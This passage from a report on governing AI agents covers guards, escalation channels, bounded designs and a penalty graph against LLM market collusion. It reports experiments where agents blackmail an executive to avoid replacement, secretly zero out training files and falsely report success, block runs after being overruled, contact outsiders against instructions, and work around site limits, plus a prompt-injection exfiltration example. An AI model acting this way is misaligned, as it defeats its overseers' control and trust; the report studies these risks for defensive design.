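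In an early test, the guard wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, a session with 5,000 harmless actions would have 20 blocks on average, enough to call a person although nothing was wrong. The guard also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the guard had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the repository's history.

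A guard can still make a reviewer's job much easier. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At the rates in that test, the guard would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person could then review about 48 actions, one in six of them dangerous, instead of all 10,000. But about two dangerous actions would go ahead without review.

### Whether agents stop and ask

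Escalation also depends on agents using the channel they have. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested this with a scenario from an earlier Anthropic study, in which an agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. Across ten models, agents blackmailed the executive in an average of 38.73% of runs without countermeasures. An escalation channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review lowered the rate to 1.21%, and adding an email bulletin about compliance lowered it to 0.85%.

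With 66,600 runs, chance can't explain a drop this large. But the guaranteed pause may also have given the agents part of what they could have gained by blackmail, so the experiment doesn't show that a channel would work as well if it only forwarded complaints to the executive in question. It also tested one agent at a time, in one invented company.

An agent may also disagree with the answer it gets. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed twelve newer models in a fictional AI laboratory. In the scenario, the agent had objected to a training run because the run would remove a model's ability to report on itself. The project lead had overruled the agent, restricted where it could post, and scheduled the run.

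Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, 11 times in secret. In one run, it replaced the files needed for training with zeros, reported success, and admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never interfered secretly. But ten of the twelve models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked or changed the run without permission and told the team in 5 to 13 of 20 runs each.

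The scenario did not test an escalation channel, and these rates shouldn't be read as a ranking of the models. Lynch and colleagues had searched for situations that led to failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The results still suggest that systems need to enforce a decision after a person makes it. In the run with the zeros, the software loaded a file without checking that it matched the approved version. That check would have blocked the agent's method even if the agent disagreed with the decision.

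In another simulation, a founder asked an agent to help close a company. In one run, GPT-5.5 found evidence that he was misleading his investors. It sent facts from his files to a lawyer and later warned the investors, although he had told it to stop. Most escalation paths lead to the agent's principal, so they don't help when the concern is about the principal. Unless a company names someone else for such cases, the agent has to choose a recipient itself, and it may be wrong that there is fraud.

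Agents also fail to stop in real situations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, some involving US government websites, and in most of them Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic didn't count the times Claude met a restriction and stopped, so the cases don't show how often it works around one.

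In September 2026, Anthropic reviewed separate incidents from cybersecurity exercises and found that the models had sometimes tried to stop the task. Such an attempt helps only if the harness lets the agent end its work and sends the reason to a person. Agents may also ask for a person too late. In the test with one backend and three languages, agents that made a truce asked for a person only after they had sabotaged one another.

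### Rare or routine escalation

One view is that agents should ask by default and act alone only where someone has decided it is safe. This makes sense when a company has few agents or is trying a new task, because the reviewer still has time to read each request. It also doesn't rely on an agent to notice when it has gone too far. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, though they may have been more cautious to begin with.

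The opposing view is that escalation should be rare and targeted. The figures from Claude Code support this for large numbers of routine actions, since people who approve dangerous commands provide little protection. Their approvals can also make a system look safer than it is, because every action is logged as approved by a person. Anthropic still advises users to review important changes to live systems themselves, which is consistent with its data if such reviews are rare enough for people to stay alert.

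A sensible compromise is to require human approval for actions that are hard to undo, affect another principal, or rest on incomplete evidence, and to let guards and action limits handle the rest. Sending fewer requests also leaves time to give the reviewer the relevant facts. However, some dangerous actions will be mistaken for routine ones and won't reach a reviewer.

Rare escalation can also miss dangers that arise only when several agents' actions are combined. A guard that checks one agent's action against its own user's wishes would have let both lorries drive to the bay, because each had a valid booking and its manager's consent. The system that manages the shared resource therefore has to trigger the escalation.

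Companies can use Anthropic's method to test whether their reviewers still pay attention. The software could occasionally replace a request with a clearly dangerous one that will never run. If reviewers approve it, the company should send them fewer requests before it hires more reviewers.

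## Designs that combine these parts, and who can impose them

Most of these measures depend on one another. A marketplace can't fine an agent without knowing who owns it, and a ban achieves little if the agent can return under a new name. Researchers have therefore proposed designs that combine identity, permissions, monitoring and penalties. These designs need someone with the authority to impose them, who is easy to find within one company but much harder to find when the agents belong to different companies.

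### Infrastructure for agents

Chan and colleagues use "agent infrastructure" to mean shared systems and protocols outside the agents that shape how agents interact with each other and the rest of the world. They compare training a model to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights and speed cameras. The term doesn't cover what an agent needs to run, such as memory and computing power.

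The table applies their list of components to the port where two haulage firms' agents book loading bays.

| Function | Components | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions to someone | Links to a legal identity, certificates, agent IDs | The port knows which firm answers for an agent, and a tester has certified which tools the agent can use |
| Shape interactions | Separate channels for agents, human oversight, message protocols, commitment devices | Agents book through their own interface, and a firm loses a deposit if its lorry doesn't arrive |
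| Detect and remedy harm | Incident reports, rollbacks | A driver can report a false booking, and the port can cancel it |

Some components are useful even if only one organisation adopts them. The port can cancel a false booking on its own, but an agent ID is useless unless the port recognises it. Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources might start with components that don't need wide adoption.

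### Dividing a task among limited agents

Another approach is to limit what each agent can do. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues argue that developers should combine narrow agents into a "bounded multi-agent system" instead of only making single agents more general. The limits can be hard, such as a small computing budget or a ban on contacting outsiders, or soft, such as a penalty for side effects.

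Suppose a company's assistant can read private files, open any web page and send email. A hidden instruction on a web page could make it email the files to an attacker. In a bounded design, one agent reads web pages, another reads private files and a third sends email. Even if the first agent follows the hidden instruction, it has no files to leak. But the agents must exchange little more than fixed fields, or the first agent could pass the instruction on to the others.

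The agents also need a coordinator. Hyland and colleagues recognise that a coordinating agent with access to everything would bring back the original danger, so they suggest limiting the coordinator too, having several coordinators check each other, and sending critical decisions to a person.

Narrow agents can also make a group less safe, because each may miss the harm in the whole task, as in Shen and colleagues' experiment and the espionage campaign that used Claude. Hyland and colleagues reply that people can inspect messages between agents more easily than the inside of a large model, but this helps only if someone checks what the steps would do together. Hyland and colleagues also accept that some tasks need a general agent, and that useful and dangerous abilities can't always be separated. Their paper argues for a position and sets out a research agenda, so it doesn't establish how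 often the benefits outweigh these drawbacks.

### A public graph of rules and penalties

*Institutional AI* is based on the concern that a trained model may still pursue goals its developers didn't intend, or behave well only during tests. It therefore proposes making obedience to the rules the most profitable choice, even for an agent that doesn't care about them.

Its main tool is the governance graph, a public list of the states an agent can be in and the permitted moves between them. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*, built one for a market in which two firms each make two products.

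| State | How a firm gets there | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | It starts here | None | – |
| Warning | The software finds signs of collusion | A public notice | The warning expires |
| Fined | The signs persist | It loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | Several rounds without signs of collusion |
| Suspended | The firms keep coordinating | It can't produce anything for a set period | The suspension expires |
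| Credited | It uses a credit earned by good conduct | Its fine level drops | It soon becomes active again |

After each round, a program compares the firms' public quantities with fixed thresholds. It looks for firms that change output in the same direction at once, for quantities that stay unusually similar, and for firms that each dominate one product. If it finds enough evidence, it opens a case, and published rules select a move in the graph. A second program checks that the graph allows this move, applies the penalty and records it in a permanent log. Before the next round, each firm sees its own status, its rival's status and advice on how to recover. The detector doesn't use a language model, so a firm can't avoid a case by arguing with it.

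Penalised firms can regain their good standing so that they have a reason to change. A firm that had lost it permanently would gain nothing by competing again, and might try to hide the collusion instead.

### Two firms that divide a market

In what economists call Cournot competition, firms choose the quantities they produce. Suppose the price of each product is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it sold. The first firm makes product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the second firm has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round.

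If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product, it will produce 60 units, the price will rise to $70 and its profit will rise to $1,800. The firms can get there without exchanging messages, because each can cut its output of one product and see whether the other firm does the same.

A penalty deters this if

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the chance that the evidence leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is about $356. A fine of 35% takes $630 of the $1,800, so it deters collusion if the chance of a fine is at least 56%. A fine of 75% needs a chance of only 26%.

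The researchers compared the graph with two alternatives, no rules and a written ban in the prompt. They paired each of three models with itself and with the others, and ran each of the six pairings 15 times under each condition, for 90 runs per condition. They rated collusion from 0 to 4 by how far the firms' specialisation and market shares exceeded the competitive level.

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
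|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, all runs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion (a rating of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average rating, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average rating, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average rating, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| Average rating, mixed pairs | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The threat of penalties was rarely enough by itself, since the software took action in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions, and rejected another 244 because the firms hadn't coordinated for long enough.

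The result is less impressive than it looks, because the software penalised the same specialisation and concentration that the rating measures. Firms that learned to avoid fines would get a better rating even if buyers gained little. Total profits fell by 16%, but the fines were part of that, so this doesn't show how much prices fell. The thresholds also leave some room for collusion. One condition for relief from fines is that a concentration index, the sum of the squared market shares, is at most 0.65. In the example above, the index is 0.54 under competition and 1 when the firms divide the market completely, so they could meet the condition while partly dividing the market.

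The graph also gave firms more information than the ban did. Its notices told them each round whether they had a problem and advised them to make both products. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the penalties and how much from the feedback.

### When a written rule is enough

The written ban explicitly covered dividing the market but had little effect overall, while a detailed prompt in the POLIS experiment prevented every violation. Several differences could explain this.

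Agents in POLIS gave up little by obeying, because the approved route was worth almost as much as the forbidden one. But in the market example, a firm that competes gives up about a fifth of the profit it could make by colluding. The ban also included an instruction for each firm to choose the quantities that maximised its own profit, and a firm might use that instruction to justify making only one product.

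Repetition also matters. An agent in POLIS decided whether to send one file to another organisation, whereas the firms played many rounds, saw which quantities were most profitable and kept notes, so they could end up dividing the market without deciding to. Agents can also recognise a forbidden transfer more easily than a forbidden pattern that depends on what another firm does.

The models differed as well. Even within the market experiment, the ban seems to have reduced collusion between Grok-4 Fast agents and increased it between GPT-5 Mini agents, though with 15 runs per pairing, these differences could be due to chance. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Until one does, it seems reasonable to rely on a written rule only when agents give up little by obeying it and each agent can tell from its own actions whether it is breaking the rule.

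### What each tier puts out of reach

Reid and colleagues describe how controls move out of a single organisation's reach as its agents start to deal with agents it doesn't govern.

| Control | One organisation | Federation | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's tools and budget | The organisation | Each member, for its own agents | Each organisation, for its own agents |
| Agent identities | The organisation | A shared identity system | Voluntary standards, with no widely trusted issuer |
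| Tracing who caused a failure | One set of logs | Logs that each member signs and shares | Possible only among those who take part |
| Monitoring all the agents | The organisation | The platform or a shared system | Nobody sees the whole |
| Testing the agents together | The organisation | Joint tests, if the agreement requires them | Simulated strangers |

An employer could already run a governance graph for its own agents, but fines may have little effect on agents that own nothing. Fines mattered in the experiment because the prompt told each agent to maximise profit. For an employer, cutting an agent's budget or permissions would probably work better.

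The graph fits most naturally in a marketplace, because the operator can see every offer, charge sellers and exclude them. But the operator has no authority over other marketplaces. Two sellers could divide their customers between two marketplaces, and each operator would see only one seller's half of the pattern.

In an open environment, nobody can fine or suspend every agent. Reid and colleagues point out that the technical parts of many controls already exist. For example, registries can withdraw faulty entries, and stock exchanges can halt trading. But no organisation has brought operators together to halt agents across platforms, and it is unclear whether an operator that triggered such a halt would have legal protection.

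Agent identities have the same problem. The web solved a similar one with Let's Encrypt, a free service that automatically issues the certificates websites need for encrypted connections. Agents have no equivalent, and nobody has both the standing and the money to create one. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because no central service can notify everyone that the identity is no longer valid. Identities that expire quickly avoid this difficulty, but they work poorly for long-running agents.

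Companies that others depend on can impose some rules without governing everyone. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026. According to Reid and colleagues, it lets the merchant and the banks involved recognise that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. Chan and colleagues suggest that a certification system could apply similar pressure by warning others not to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without encryption.

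### Standards and official guidance

Governments have started working on the missing parts, especially identity. SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a programme in February to develop standards for agents' identity, security and ability to work together. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, sets out a draft concept for a project at NIST's cybersecurity centre, which builds example designs from commercially available technology. Companies can copy these designs, but NIST generally can't force them to.

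Singapore's media and technology regulator released a governance framework for agents in January 2026. Australia's signals intelligence agency and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance have published advice on adopting agents carefully. Reid and colleagues list both as guidance for governing single agents. Guidance on groups of agents is less mature, partly because there are no good standards for testing such groups. A group's behaviour changes as its members adapt to each other, and the number of situations to test grows very quickly with the number of agents.

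Message formats are further along, as Agent2Agent is now under the Linux Foundation and companies can adopt it without relying on Google alone. But agents that share a message format may still be unable to check one another's identities. Reid and colleagues warn that large vendors may adopt incompatible systems or implement the same standard differently, which would tie customers to one vendor.

Technical standards do not settle who is legally responsible for an agent, so Blycha and colleagues propose an independent registry that ties each agent to a person or company. Software would check each action against the contracts and laws that apply to it, and could withdraw the agent's authority. A state could make registration compulsory, whereas a marketplace cannot impose it on agents outside the marketplace. The proposal has not yet been validated empirically, and one state's registry would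 not bind agents that operate from another state.

Courts may also push developers towards stronger controls. Blycha and colleagues report that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit followed several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. Such a lawsuit can reach a company without agents' owners having to agree, but only after the event and if someone can identify the company.

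### Power over the rules

Whoever runs such a system gains power over everyone who depends on it. A marketplace that also sells its own goods, for example, could set the thresholds so that the software fines its rivals but not its own agents. A public graph and a permanent log would make this easier to notice, but they wouldn't give the rivals a vote on the rules. *Institutional AI* leaves rules for safely changing the graph, and a separation of powers within it, to future research.

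Hyland and colleagues would spread power by giving different agents, and perhaps different owners, separate parts of a task. They acknowledge that this brings familiar problems, such as industries gaining control of their regulators and some groups having too little say. A neutral body, rather than a marketplace, could run the registry or the graph, but somebody would have to choose and fund it.

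### The cost to small developers

Certificates, audits and joint tests cost a small developer more per customer than a large one. For example, a $20,000 certificate costs $20 per customer for a firm with 1,000 customers and two cents for a firm with a million. If marketplaces admitted only certified agents, some small developers would have to leave or rent their agents from a large platform.

Identity requirements could have the same effect. As Reid and colleagues note, commercial platforms can give identities to their own agents but have no incentive to give them to others, so people who run agents on their own computers have no similar source of identities. A free public issuer, like Let's Encrypt for website certificates, would remove much of this disadvantage. Requirements could also depend on what an agent can do, so that an agent needs a certificate to move money but not to read public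 timetables.

### Agents outside the system

Some agents will never join. Their owners may see no benefit or want to avoid responsibility. Other agents may have no owner in practice. Reid and colleagues describe agents that could copy themselves, obtain their own computing power and evade shutdown. No registry could switch these off, because nobody controls all the computers they might run on.

Organisations can refuse to deal with unregistered agents, as Blycha and colleagues recommend, but only if they can recognise those agents. If a port gives agents their own booking interface, an unregistered agent can use the website for human customers instead. Tests for telling people from software are becoming less effective as agents improve.

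The port could require a verified account and a deposit from everyone who books a bay, human or not. It could then charge the account holder for a false booking without working out who or what made it. A public website that doesn't require an account lacks this protection, so its operator has to assume that some visitors are agents that don't follow anyone's rules.
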